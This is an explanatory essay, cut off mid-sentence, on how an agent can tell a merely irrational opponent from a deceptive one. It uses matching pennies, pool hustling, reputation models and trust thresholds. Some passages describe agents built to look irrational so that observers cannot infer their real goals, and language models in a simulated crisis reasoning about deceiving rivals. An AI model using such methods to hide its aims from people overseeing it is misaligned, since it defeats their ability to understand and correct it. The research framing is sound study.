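# Probing an Opponent Whose Irrational Behaviour May Be Deliberate Deception

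## The problem and the concepts needed to state it

A pool hustler is a skilled player who loses small games on purpose so that a stranger will agree to play for more money. The hustler misses easy shots and, after a few games, proposes a bigger stake. The stranger then has to decide whether to accept, with little evidence of how good the other player is. The bigger game is an easy win if the other player really is bad at pool, but accepting it is a mistake if the earlier losses were deliberate. Refusing is safe but may mean giving up a profit.

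When an opponent's moves look like errors, an agent must choose how to play before it knows the reason for them. Card players, negotiators, computer-security teams, and software agents that bargain or compete with each other all face versions of this decision. A *merely irrational opponent* plays oddly because of real errors or limits, with no hidden plan. A *deceptive opponent* is a capable player that acts oddly on purpose to shape what others expect, then exploits those expectations.

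Watching a player for longer does not necessarily show whether they are a beginner or a hustler. A hustler who knows how beginners play can miss the shots a beginner would miss, and while the act is perfect, their records are the same. Unlike a beginner, the hustler gives up money by playing badly, which makes sense only if there is a larger sum to win later.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

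Matching pennies is a much simpler game than pool for thinking about this problem. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Here the agent is always the player who wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not, and the opponent gets the reverse. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, this is a *zero-sum game*.

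In a *repeated game*, the same players meet round after round and can remember what happened, as in a hundred rounds of matching pennies or the hustler's whole evening. Repetition makes the hustle possible, because a player who deliberately loses a round can profit from it only in later rounds. It also changes what counts as a mistake, since the hustler's missed shot hurts him in the current game but helps him over the evening. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of what rationality means for artificial agents, separate behaviour that is suboptimal whatever the agent's goal from behaviour that only looks irrational, for instance because the observer does not know the goal.

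A *strategy* is a rule for choosing moves, and a *mixed strategy* is a rule that sets probabilities, such as "heads 60% of the time, tails 40%". Suppose the agent plays heads with probability *p* and the opponent plays heads with probability *q*, each choosing independently. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and a little algebra gives the agent's expected payoff per round:

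(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

The other definitions can all be checked against this formula.

A *best response* is the strategy that earns most against a given opponent strategy. If the opponent favours heads at all, the second bracket is positive, so the agent earns most by maximising the first bracket, which means playing heads every time. Even against an opponent who plays heads 51% of the time, the best response is heads in every round, for an average gain of 0.02. Best responses are extreme in larger games too. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of a poker player who always folds. Always raising wins far more from that player than careful play does, because a careful strategy will sometimes fold a bad hand.

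A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. When *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so the agent's expected payoff is zero against any opponent, whether expert, beginner or hustler. Zero is therefore the *game value*, the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. Other games can have a nonzero value. If a match on heads paid the agent 2 instead of 1, with the opponent losing 2, the agent could guarantee an expected 0.2 a round by playing heads two times in five.

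The guarantee is about average results, so an equilibrium player can still have a bad run. It also depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, so a driver who follows the first will hit a driver who follows the second.

*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent can win against the strategy beyond the opponent's own game value. In matching pennies, a fair coin toss has exploitability 0, playing heads 60% of the time has 0.2, and always playing heads has 1, the maximum.

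Exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case, and two strategies with the same worst case can get very different results against a particular opponent. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 loses an average of 1/4 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Changing the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 turns that into a gain of 1/4. Both strategies have an exploitability of 1/4, so the player does half a point a round better against this opponent without becoming more exploitable. This is possible because the player's original strategy was already exploitable. Ge and colleagues argue that this is usually the case in large games, where an exact equilibrium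 is too hard to compute and players have to use exploitable strategies.

### Two ways to be wrong

To do better than equilibrium, an agent needs an *opponent model*, which is an estimate of how its opponent chooses actions. The standard survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), uses "model" more broadly, for any function that takes some of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or a label like "aggressive". One of the oldest modelling rules it describes is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy. After seven heads and three tails, the model puts the chance of heads at 70%, and the best response to that model is to play heads.

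Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has played only heads. If the agent always plays heads, it earns 1 a round while the opponent keeps playing heads, but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to tails. Playing heads 60% of the time reduces both the average gain and the average loss to 0.2 a round. In this game, any departure from equilibrium that could earn the agent more also exposes it to an equal loss.

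The agent can go wrong in two ways. *Mistaken trust* is treating a deceptive opponent as merely irrational, as the stranger does by accepting the big game and then facing a much better player. *Mistaken suspicion* is treating a merely irrational opponent as deceptive, as the stranger does by walking away from someone who really cannot play. In matching pennies, an agent that tosses a fair coin against an opponent who always plays heads breaks even on average, when it could win 1 every round.

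The second error is easy to overlook because nobody sees the money the agent failed to win, but the amount can be substantial. Ganzfried and Sandholm built a poker program that started from an approximate equilibrium, detected where the opponent's betting departed from it, and computed a best response to the resulting model. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the program won significantly more than the approximate equilibrium against several opponents, including entrants in recent computer poker competitions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, describe the same dilemma for zero-sum games in general: equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, while a best response to an estimated model has no safety guarantee and performs poorly when the estimate is wrong.

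But mistaken trust is a worse problem than an inaccurate estimate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the agent uses fictitious play and starts with heads because it has no earlier moves to count. The opponent plays heads for ten rounds, and the agent wins 10. Then the opponent switches to tails. Heads leads the count until the end of round 20, so the agent keeps playing heads and loses ten rounds in a row, which brings it back to zero. If the players had agreed to triple the stake after round 10, the agent would finish 20 down.

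The model was perfectly accurate for those first ten rounds. More data would have made things worse, since after fifty heads the agent would have needed fifty tails to change its prediction. An agent that counts only the most recent rounds recovers sooner, but an opponent can also mislead it sooner and at a smaller loss to itself.

Many modelling methods cannot defend against the switch because they assume it will not happen. Albrecht and Stone's basic questions about any method include whether it assumes that the other agent's behaviour is fixed or may change. Early methods assumed fixed behaviour to keep the problem manageable, and many later ones still did when their survey appeared. The surveyed methods that allow change usually limit it, for example by assuming that the opponent eventually settles down or moves between a few stationary strategies. Some such limit is hard to avoid because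 there is essentially no constraint on what another agent may do in future, but a deceptive opponent has every reason to do whatever the limit excludes.

### Exploring an opponent that can react

An agent that is unsure about its opponent might try to find out more. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly for the information it will bring. The textbook case is a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, so trying the others occasionally is worthwhile. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, a common rule is to take a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise take the action that seems best so far.

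A *probe* is an action taken at least partly to learn how an opponent responds. It is also a move in the game, because the opponent sees it, remembers it and may react, which can change the behaviour the agent wanted to learn about. In a fixed environment such as a slot machine, exploring costs a coin but does not change the odds.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much an agent can lose by testing an opponent. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated version, an opponent might cooperate until the other player first defects, and never again. An agent that defects once to see what happens will learn this rule but lose the opponent's future cooperation, which was most of what made the rule valuable to it. A gambler who tests a slot machine loses only a coin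 and can carry on playing.

Probing in matching pennies poses a different difficulty. The agent sees the opponent's coin in every round, so it can learn how often heads comes up without probing. It wants to know whether the opponent will keep playing heads once the agent commits to heads, and the only direct way to find out is to commit. A deceptive opponent can let a small commitment succeed and wait for a larger one, just as the hustler lets the stranger win at five dollars a game. Good results from a small commitment are therefore weak evidence about what will happen at higher stakes, and the opponent has meanwhile learned that the agent will act on the apparent bias towards heads.

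Albrecht and Stone compare exploring an opponent with related problems, such as experimental design and active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to ask about. Work in those fields usually assumes that the cost of a query and its possible outcomes are known beforehand. With an opponent, the long-term cost of a probe is unknown at the start, and it may be unclear what counts as an outcome. Most methods for inferring an agent's plans from its actions avoid the issue by assuming that the observer does not interact with the agent.

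### How the question developed

The idea that an agent should deliberately explore its opponents' behaviour goes back at least to the late 1990s. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) combined a method for learning models of rivals with a strategy for exploring their behaviour. Their agent outperformed non-adaptive and reinforcement-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and exploration improved its results significantly. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several, so that the agent could judge an action by its long-term contribution.

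That work examines what an agent can gain by learning about others. The opposite worry is that others can profit from how the agent learns, and its usual name comes from the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm. *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (Sandholm, 2007) argued that in many settings without cooperation, if not most, researchers should increasingly treat the learning itself as strategic. Ge and colleagues credit that article with the problem of "being taught and exploited". Ganzfried and Sandholm describe it as an opponent playing a certain way for several rounds to trick an agent that is trying to exploit it, then exploiting that agent. Much of the later research on zero-sum games is about ways to cap the resulting loss.

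Progress on probing itself was slower. Albrecht and Stone listed "safe and efficient model exploration" among nine open problems in their survey. They credited Carmel and Markovitch with recognising its importance almost twenty years earlier, and noted that it had received relatively little attention since. The existing solutions they described look ahead through the possible consequences of each action, and the computation grows exponentially, which makes them impractical in complex settings. Albrecht and Stone were concerned that a probe might change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, but they did not single out the case in which the other agent wants the probe to mislead.

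Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi write that safe exploration matters particularly because agents that appear irrational may be rational and deceptive. They add that the two may be very hard to tell apart, and that mistaking one for the other is especially harmful if the opponent turns out to be deceptive. Most of the methods they found for dealing with deceptive agents were specific to particular domains. Some try to uncover an agent's true intent, and others, in models of security patrols, deal with attackers who misreport what they want. Their survey, since revised, lists as an open question how to distinguish actual irrationality from deceptive behaviour in artificial agents, "especially in adversarial settings".

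## Listing the possible explanations for odd behaviour

An opponent that plays oddly may be incompetent or deceptive, but it may also have made an isolated mistake, have a goal the agent has not considered, or expect the agent to follow a different convention. Each explanation predicts different next moves, so an agent that considers only incompetence and deception will misread some opponents.

### Explanations that involve no deception

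The simplest explanation is *execution noise*, in which a player chooses a sound move but makes a different one by accident. Game theorists call this a "trembling hand", after a 1975 idea of the economist Reinhard Selten. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included such slips in a simulated nuclear crisis between language models. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that model, so its rival had to infer the reason for the escalation. Elsewhere in the simulation, a model concluded that an opponent's mismatched signals meant "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and chose to assume deception.

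An opponent's behaviour may also look odd because the observer made a mistake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish irrational behaviour from unreliable observations, where the record contains a move that never happened. An agent should leave such moves out of its opponent model.

A player with *limited computation* stops thinking before it finds the best move. Herbert Simon, who called this bounded rationality, proposed that people take the first option that meets a standard instead of searching for the best one. Unlike slips, these errors tend to recur. For example, a pool player who never thinks beyond the current shot will keep leaving the cue ball in a bad place. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe research in which models that treated people as rational apart from random noise did significantly worse than models that included systematic biases.

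*Random exploration* looks similar for a while, but the player's worst moves are part of how it learns. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that this behaviour should not be called irrational in a reinforcement-learning agent, whereas random behaviour from a person is better evidence of irrationality. The probing agent should therefore consider what kind of opponent it faces when deciding how much weight to give each explanation.

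A player with *unknown payoffs* is pursuing something the agent has not accounted for. A pool player who keeps missing left-handed shots, for example, may be practising them. A player from *a different equilibrium* has ordinary goals but the wrong expectations about everyone else, like a driver who keeps right in a country where others keep left. The label "merely irrational" fits neither player well, since neither is making an error given its own goals and expectations. An agent that expects to profit from their mistakes may find that the driver adapts within a day, or that the pool player never cared about the money.

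### Adding the two kinds of pretence

A deceptive opponent can feign weakness, as the hustler does, or feign recklessness by acting as though it will hurt itself to hurt others. The table lists both alongside the innocent explanations. Its predictions are tendencies, and several explanations can be true at once. For example, a hustler also misses some shots by accident.

| Explanation | Where the odd moves come from | What to expect next |
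|---|---|---|
| Execution noise | A sound choice goes wrong on the way out | Isolated errors, unrelated to the stakes, with sound play straight afterwards |
| Limited computation | The player stops searching too early | The same errors in the same kinds of position, and more of them when the position is complicated or time is short |
| Random exploration | A learner tries actions to see what they earn | Errors scattered over all the available actions, becoming rarer if the learner explores less over time; lucky discoveries recur |
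| Unknown payoffs | The moves serve a goal the agent has not considered | Steady behaviour that continues at higher stakes and changes when something affects the hidden goal |
| Different equilibrium | The player expects others to follow another convention | Consistent moves that would work well against that convention, and a change once the player sees what others do |
| Feigned weakness | A capable player loses on purpose | Errors while little is at stake, then a sharp improvement when the stakes rise or the agent commits itself |
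| Feigned recklessness | A capable player accepts a loss to frighten others | Harsh answers to early challenges, especially with many encounters to come, and milder ones near the end |

A deceiver can imitate any of the innocent explanations in the table. The hustler imitates a player with limited computation, and attackers in security games can fake unusual payoffs by acting as if they valued different targets. But a deceiver must eventually stop imitating to profit, so the most useful differences in the table concern rising stakes, commitment and the approaching end of the game. Statistical tests can compare the explanations against a record of play, provided the table includes the right one.

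### Measuring behaviour that serves no plausible goal

Calling a move an error usually requires knowing what the player wanted, but Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that an observer can identify some behaviour as irrational without knowing the goal. Their example is a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for two of those dishes but right for the other, so it is not a sign of irrationality. Heating the oven is irrational because it helps with none of them. Getting out a frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup is also irrational, because the sequence wastes effort whichever dish the cook has in mind.

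Their *rationality measure* puts a number on this. For each candidate goal, the observer divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes everything the cook has done so far. The score is the largest of these ratios:

rationality = max over goals *g* of (cheapest cost of *g*) ÷ (cheapest cost of *g*, including the observed actions)

Suppose the eggs take 10 minutes, the soup 20 and the potatoes 30. Ten minutes of peeling is already part of the potato plan, so the potato ratio is 30/30 and the score is 1, the maximum. If the cook spends ten minutes on the oven instead, the ratios are 10/20, 20/30 and 30/40, and the score is 0.75. Using the largest ratio gives the cook the benefit of the doubt, because the score falls below 1 only when the behaviour is wasteful for every goal on the list.

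Masters and Sardina wanted to correct a fault in programs that infer goals from actions. In one of their examples, an agent heads straight for one of three destinations and then starts walking aimlessly in circles. A standard formula raised the probability of that destination from 97% before the circling to 98% after it. Their own formula uses the rationality measure to moderate confidence in a goal. With it, the probability began at 98%, fell to 43% after two loops, and was 34% by the tenth visit to the same square, close to the one in three of a random guess.

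Masters and Sardina name three possible explanations for a low score: the agent is deliberately deceptive, it is actually irrational ("mad or drunk"), or its costs differ from those the observer assumed. The score does not identify which explanation is right, but they suggest using a very low score to flag an agent for further surveillance, perhaps by a human.

The score also depends on which goals are on the list. Heating the oven makes sense if the cook might be baking a cake. Adding "win a bigger game later" to a pool player's possible goals can show that the player may be hustling. But it will also make the beginner's misses look rational, and with enough goals on the list, almost any behaviour would score well.

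### Looking irrational on purpose

If observers judge how much they know by how irrational an agent appears, a deceiver can appear irrational on purpose. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, designed an agent that does this to hide its real destination from an observer who knows of several possible ones.

The method starts from *action values*. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts well from then on. For each possible destination, the program adds up how far each action so far fell short of the best one available. The total is zero for a perfect route to that destination and negative otherwise. The irrationality measure, *IM*, is 1 minus the highest of these totals, so it equals 1 for a route that is perfect for some destination and rises as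 the route gets worse for all of them. (Masters and Sardina's score runs the other way, falling from 1 as behaviour becomes less rational.) At each step the deceptive agent takes the action *a* that maximises

(1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × *IM*(*o*, *a*)

*Q* is the action value for the real destination, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *o* is the history of moves so far. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much looking irrational counts in the agent's choices. When *α* is 0, the agent takes the honest route. In one illustration with *α* at 0.3, it wanders away from both the real and false destinations before heading for the real one.

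To measure the deception, Liu and colleagues took the probability that an observing program assigned to the most likely false destination, subtracted the probability it assigned to the real one, and averaged the result over each journey. An honest agent scored −0.24, the agent with *α* at 0.3 scored −0.13, and a version that put more weight on irrationality scored about −0.01, so the real destination looked barely more likely than the most likely false one. With *α* at 0.5, some deceptive routes were more than four times as long as the honest one.

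They also showed routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a route, people guessed little better than chance, and the deceptive agents still misled them at the three-quarter mark. The warning also seems to have caused mistaken suspicion. Early in the honest agent's journeys, people on average rated a false destination as more likely than the real one, presumably because they suspected a trick. However, the participants had little incentive to get the answer right.

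Because the formula still gives weight to reward, the agent's odd behaviour has a limit. Its route becomes more rational as it nears the destination, whereas a drunk's route need not. An observer can look for this change, but it may come too late to be useful. Whether the observer learns the truth afterwards also matters. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed an observer the full route and the real goal after each journey. Existing deceptive planners, which are designed for an observer that never learns, became much less effective. A planner that accounted for how the observer would update kept deceiving it.

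Maximising apparent irrationality is also a crude way to deceive, because it rewards strange behaviour even when that behaviour doesn't affect what the observer does. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) calls the result of optimising a separate deception score "deception for the sake of deception", and warns that it can reduce overall performance. It instead studies a game between an attacker and a defender in which deception arises only where it improves the defender's results. In one example, the defender's early moves lead the attacker to assign probabilities of 53% and 47% to the two situations it could be in, which makes both targets look equally bad. Such a deceiver would act oddly only when it expected to gain from the attacker's response, so a rationality measure would have less odd behaviour to detect.

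### Why recklessness can pay

Feigned recklessness is harder to understand than a hustle, because the player threatens to do something that would hurt the player. The standard example is a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In each town in turn, one rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. Later rivals see what happened to earlier ones.

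Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give a model in which the payoffs in each town can look like this:

| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | *a*, which is more than 1 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Fighting costs the chain 1, but it might scare off later rivals. Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the payoffs. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare, so it will share and the rival will enter. Fighting in the next-to-last town cannot change that, so the chain will share in that town too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so every rival enters.

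Kreps and Wilson made rivals slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. Suppose rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is aggressive and gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. Otherwise, it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. A rival expects 0.5 − *F* from entering, where *F* is the probability that the chain will fight, so it should enter when *F* is below 0.5.

In the last town, only an aggressive chain fights, so *F* equals *p*, the rival's belief that the chain is aggressive. The rival stays out only if *p* is above 0.5.

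With two towns left, an ordinary chain might fight to impress the last rival. If ordinary chains always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight, keep its belief at 10%, and enter anyway. If they never fought, a single fight would prove that the chain was aggressive, so an ordinary chain could give up 1 to gain the larger amount *a*. The ordinary chain therefore has to fight some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's belief to 0.5 and leaves it indifferent about entering. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is *p*/*F*. Setting this to 0.5 gives *F* = *p*/0.5, and entry is profitable only when *p* is below 0.25.

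The argument repeats for three towns, four towns and so on, and the threshold halves each time. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if *p* is above 0.5 to the power *n*. Here are the figures for a rival whose belief is still 10%:

| Towns left | Rival stays out if its belief exceeds | Chance of a fight | Rival's expected payoff from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 100% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 80% | −0.3 |
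| 3 | 12.5% | 40% | +0.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | +0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | +0.4 |

When a chain operates in twenty towns, the first seventeen rivals stay out and the eighteenth enters. An ordinary chain then fights with probability one third. If it shares the market, rivals know it is ordinary and the last two enter as well. If it fights, rivals' belief that it is not ordinary rises to 25%, and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out.

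In the first seventeen towns the ordinary chain collects its full profit without starting a price war. A rival that tested it would lose 0.5 and learn nothing about which kind of chain it faced, because both kinds would certainly fight with five or more towns left. Fighting at that stage is the ordinary chain's best response, even though it looks reckless.

In a long game, even a very small doubt is enough to keep rivals out, such as a one-in-a-thousand suspicion with more than ten towns to go. But the chain must care enough about the future. An ordinary chain gives in to the first challenge if it values income from the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of income now. Kreps and Wilson also show that the pattern of play is essentially unique if players never rely on threats they would not carry out and a fight never makes rivals think the chain is less aggressive.

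*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar results by giving rivals a different doubt. In its model, a chain that chooses freely always loses in the short run by fighting, but rivals suspect that it may be following a fixed rule, such as "always fight". Some of their reasons overlap with the innocent explanations above, since the chain may be playing a larger game elsewhere, or its managers may disagree and fail to act as one rational player. Suppose a price war leaves a rival with nothing, and staying out is worth at least three quarters of what peaceful entry would bring. If rivals initially see a one in a thousand chance that the chain is following the fixed rule, a chain that always fights will face at most four entries, however many towns it has. At one in a million the limit is nine, and at one in a billion it is fourteen.

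Milgrom and Roberts also allow for a chain that always shares, which encourages a rival with little to lose to test the chain early. They find that a reputation is worth more the more often the chain can use it, so an agent should take the possibility of feigned recklessness more seriously when its opponent has many encounters ahead. Government studies in the early twentieth century found that shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but Milgrom and Roberts say it is difficult to tell whether any of this was meant to deter others.

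The main weakness of these models is that their results depend on which doubt the modeller adds. Kreps and Wilson suspected, but did not prove, that a clever choice of doubt could produce almost any outcome, and wrote that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. An agent listing possible explanations faces the same difficulty. For example, a rival that rules out truly aggressive chains cannot be fooled by a chain pretending to be aggressive, but it will end up in a price war whenever it meets one that truly is.

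### Luring and deterring

Feigned weakness usually lures the victim into taking too much risk, as when the stranger accepts the bigger game. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies this against learners that respond only to how often an opponent has played each action. Its *deception bonus* is how much more the best deceptive strategy earns than the best fixed mixed strategy. One model in Payne's simulation produced similar reasoning about how its rival might "interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

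Feigned recklessness usually deters the victim, who then takes too little risk, like the seventeen rivals who stay away from an ordinary chain. These rivals and the hustler's victim both mistakenly trust an act, but they need opposite corrections. Caution protects the stranger from the hustler, but the chain wants its rivals to be cautious.

An opponent can also profit from appearing weak without setting a trap. Kreps and Wilson describe a monopolist with a large factory that may earn more from a durable product by pretending its factory is small, because buyers then do not expect it to flood the market later.

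Luring and deterring leave different records. A deceiver who lures takes losses from the start, so the agent sees many rounds of bad play before the switch, and discovers the deception when it loses. A deceiver who deters loses nothing until somebody challenges it. Rivals who stay out see no fights, lose no money, and may never learn that an ordinary chain was bluffing.

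## Working out what each mistake would cost

An agent that cannot yet tell a hustler from a beginner can still choose sensibly if it has a rough idea of how likely deception is and how bad each mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the agent can either play safely, for instance by following an equilibrium strategy, or exploit the opponent's apparent errors. Compared with safe play, exploiting gains *G* if the errors are real and loses *L* if the opponent is deceptive. *G* is therefore the cost of mistaken suspicion, and *L* is the cost of mistaken trust. If *q* now stands for the probability that the opponent is deceptive, the average advantage of exploiting over safe play is

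(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

This is positive when

*q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

When the loss from being deceived (*L*) equals the gain from exploiting a real weakness (*G*), the agent should exploit the apparent weakness if the chance of deception is below one half. When *L* is nine times *G*, the threshold drops to one in ten. A hustler could create the second case by claiming to lack skill and asking for odds, so that the stranger puts up $90 against the hustler's $10. If beginners always lose and hustlers always win, the stranger makes $5 a game on average when the chance of a hustle is 5%, breaks even at 10%, and loses $10 at 20%. The stranger should therefore refuse the game at 20%, even though the other player is four times as likely to be a beginner as a hustler.

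The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, gave the same rule in terms of odds: trust someone if the odds that they are trustworthy exceed *L*/*G*. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner phoned a London banker because he needed £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. The banker arranged it within minutes, without a contract. The possible loss was £200,000, but the gain was future business of uncertain value. If that business was worth £10,000, the banker needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

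The probability is often the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Coleman points out that people look for information that will move their estimate well away from the break-even point, in either direction. An agent whose estimate is already far below that point gains little from refining it.

The economist Harvey James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objected that Coleman's rule takes the probability as given and allows only trusting or walking away. James's model adds the option of paying to monitor the other party. He also cites experiments by Snijders and Keren in which people were less likely to honour trust when they had more to gain by abusing it. In a zero-sum game, the deceiver gains whatever the agent loses, so raising the stake increases *L* and gives the opponent more reason to deceive. An estimate of *q* from five-dollar games may therefore be far too low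 for a hundred-dollar game.

An opponent can also distort the agent's estimates of *G* and *L*. In network marketing, members sell to and sign up people they know. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters present the drawbacks of recruiting friends and family as benefits, which makes joining look rational to someone who would otherwise have refused. An agent should be wary of figures for *G* and *L* that came from the opponent.

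### Missed opportunity and risk

An agent can also exploit its opponent partially. If it plays heads 60% of the time in matching pennies instead of every time, *G* and *L* shrink equally, so the break-even probability is still one half. An agent that knew *q* and cared only about its average payoff would therefore have no reason to compromise unless *q* was exactly one half. Partial exploitation makes sense for an agent that does not know how much to trust its own beliefs.

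*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures how much payoff an agent can lose through that compromise. It compares the agent's expected payoff with what the agent would have earned by knowing the opponent's strategy. The paper calls the largest possible shortfall the *missed opportunity* when the agent's belief is correct, and the *risk* when the belief may be wrong by any amount.

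Suppose the agent believes that its opponent always plays heads. It plays the best response to that belief with probability *λ*, its level of trust, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If the belief is right, the agent earns an average of *λ* per round when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of 1 − *λ*. If the opponent always plays tails instead, the agent loses an average of *λ* per round when it could have won 1, a shortfall of 1 + *λ*.

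| Trust level *λ* | Chance of playing heads | Payoff if the belief is right | Missed opportunity | Payoff if the opponent always plays tails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The risk is 1 even for an agent that ignores its belief and flips a fair coin, because it still fails to win the 1 that was available. Using the risk as *L* in the break-even rule would therefore be a mistake. Compared with safe play, the agent loses only *λ*.

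No strategy can improve on these figures. Take any strategy that falls at most 1 − *λ* short of the best possible payoff when the agent's belief is correct, and let *h* be the probability that it plays heads when the agent believes its opponent always plays tails. If that belief is correct, the agent earns 1 − 2*h*. The best possible payoff is 1, so 1 − 2*h* must be at least *λ*. If the opponent instead always plays heads, the agent still plays heads with probability *h*, because its choice depends only on its belief. It then earns 2*h* − 1, which is at most −*λ*. It could have earned 1, so its shortfall is at least 1 + *λ*.

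Li and colleagues extend the result to other games in which each player makes one choice. Three quantities matter:

- *μ* is the largest expected payoff, positive or negative, that can arise against the strategies the agent considers possible.
- *ν* is the value of the game to the agent.
- *η* is the greatest distance between two of those strategies, found by adding up the differences in their probabilities. It is at most 2.

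An agent that mixes a best response with safe play, as above, can keep its missed opportunity to (1 − *λ*)(*μ* − *ν*) and its risk to

(1 − *λ*)(*μ* − *ν*) + *λμη*

In matching pennies, *μ* is 1, *ν* is 0 and *η* is 2, which gives 1 − *λ* and 1 + *λ* again. When a game's value is zero and the opponent might use any strategy, the two limits become (1 − *λ*)*μ* and (1 + *λ*)*μ*, and Li and colleagues prove that in some such games no strategy can improve on these limits. But in one of their two-action examples, the agent faces no trade-off because one of its actions is best against every opponent.

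If all the strategies on the agent's list of possible explanations are similar, *η* is small and so is the risk calculated from the formula. But the theorem assumes that the opponent's real strategy is on the list. An agent that leaves out deceptive opponents will calculate a low risk and may still suffer a large loss.

Li and colleagues also prove bounds for games that move from one situation to another over time, but these upper and lower bounds match only up to constant factors. Their case study is a game of this kind between a ranger and a poacher. They took tracking data on 32 elephants in Hwange National Park in Zimbabwe from 2009 to 2017, split it into rainy and dry seasons, and divided the area into nine squares. In each season both players pick a square. If they pick the same one, the ranger scores the number of elephants there and the poacher scores −2. Otherwise the poacher scores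 the number of elephants in its square, and the ranger loses that number. If the poacher attacks a square with ten elephants, the ranger scores 10 for guarding that square and −10 for guarding any other.

They tested different levels of trust against six types of poacher and reported the same trade-off between opportunity and risk. One type always went to the square with the most elephants, one went to the square with the second most, and one chose at random. A fourth played its safe strategy, and a fifth switched to that strategy if the ranger guarded the square with the most elephants more than half the time. The sixth was a neural network produced by simulated evolution. None was designed to build up a false pattern and then break it, so the study measures the harm from honest errors in the ranger's beliefs better than the harm from deliberate deception.

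### What a deceiver can win from a learner

To estimate what it could lose to a hustle, the agent needs to know how much a deceiver could win by exploiting the way it learns. Against a learner that uses fictitious play in matching pennies, the earlier trick of ten heads followed by ten tails works at any length. A deceiver that plays 50 heads and then 50 tails breaks even at constant stakes, but finishes 50 ahead if the stakes double after the heads.

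Constant stakes don't make the learner safe. An opponent that knows the learner's rule can do much better with the same 50 heads and 50 tails by changing their order. Suppose the learner plays heads whenever the counts are level. The opponent starts with tails and wins. Tails now leads, so the learner plays tails, and the opponent plays heads and wins again. The counts are level again, and the opponent can repeat these two moves until it has won all 100 rounds.

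Ahmadi and colleagues, in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, measure such gains against an honest benchmark. The honest player announces a fixed mixed strategy and sticks to it, and the other player best-responds. The most that a player can earn this way is its *Stackelberg value*. Randomising does not count as deception here, because an honest player can announce the probabilities without revealing the next move. Over *T* rounds, the deception bonus is

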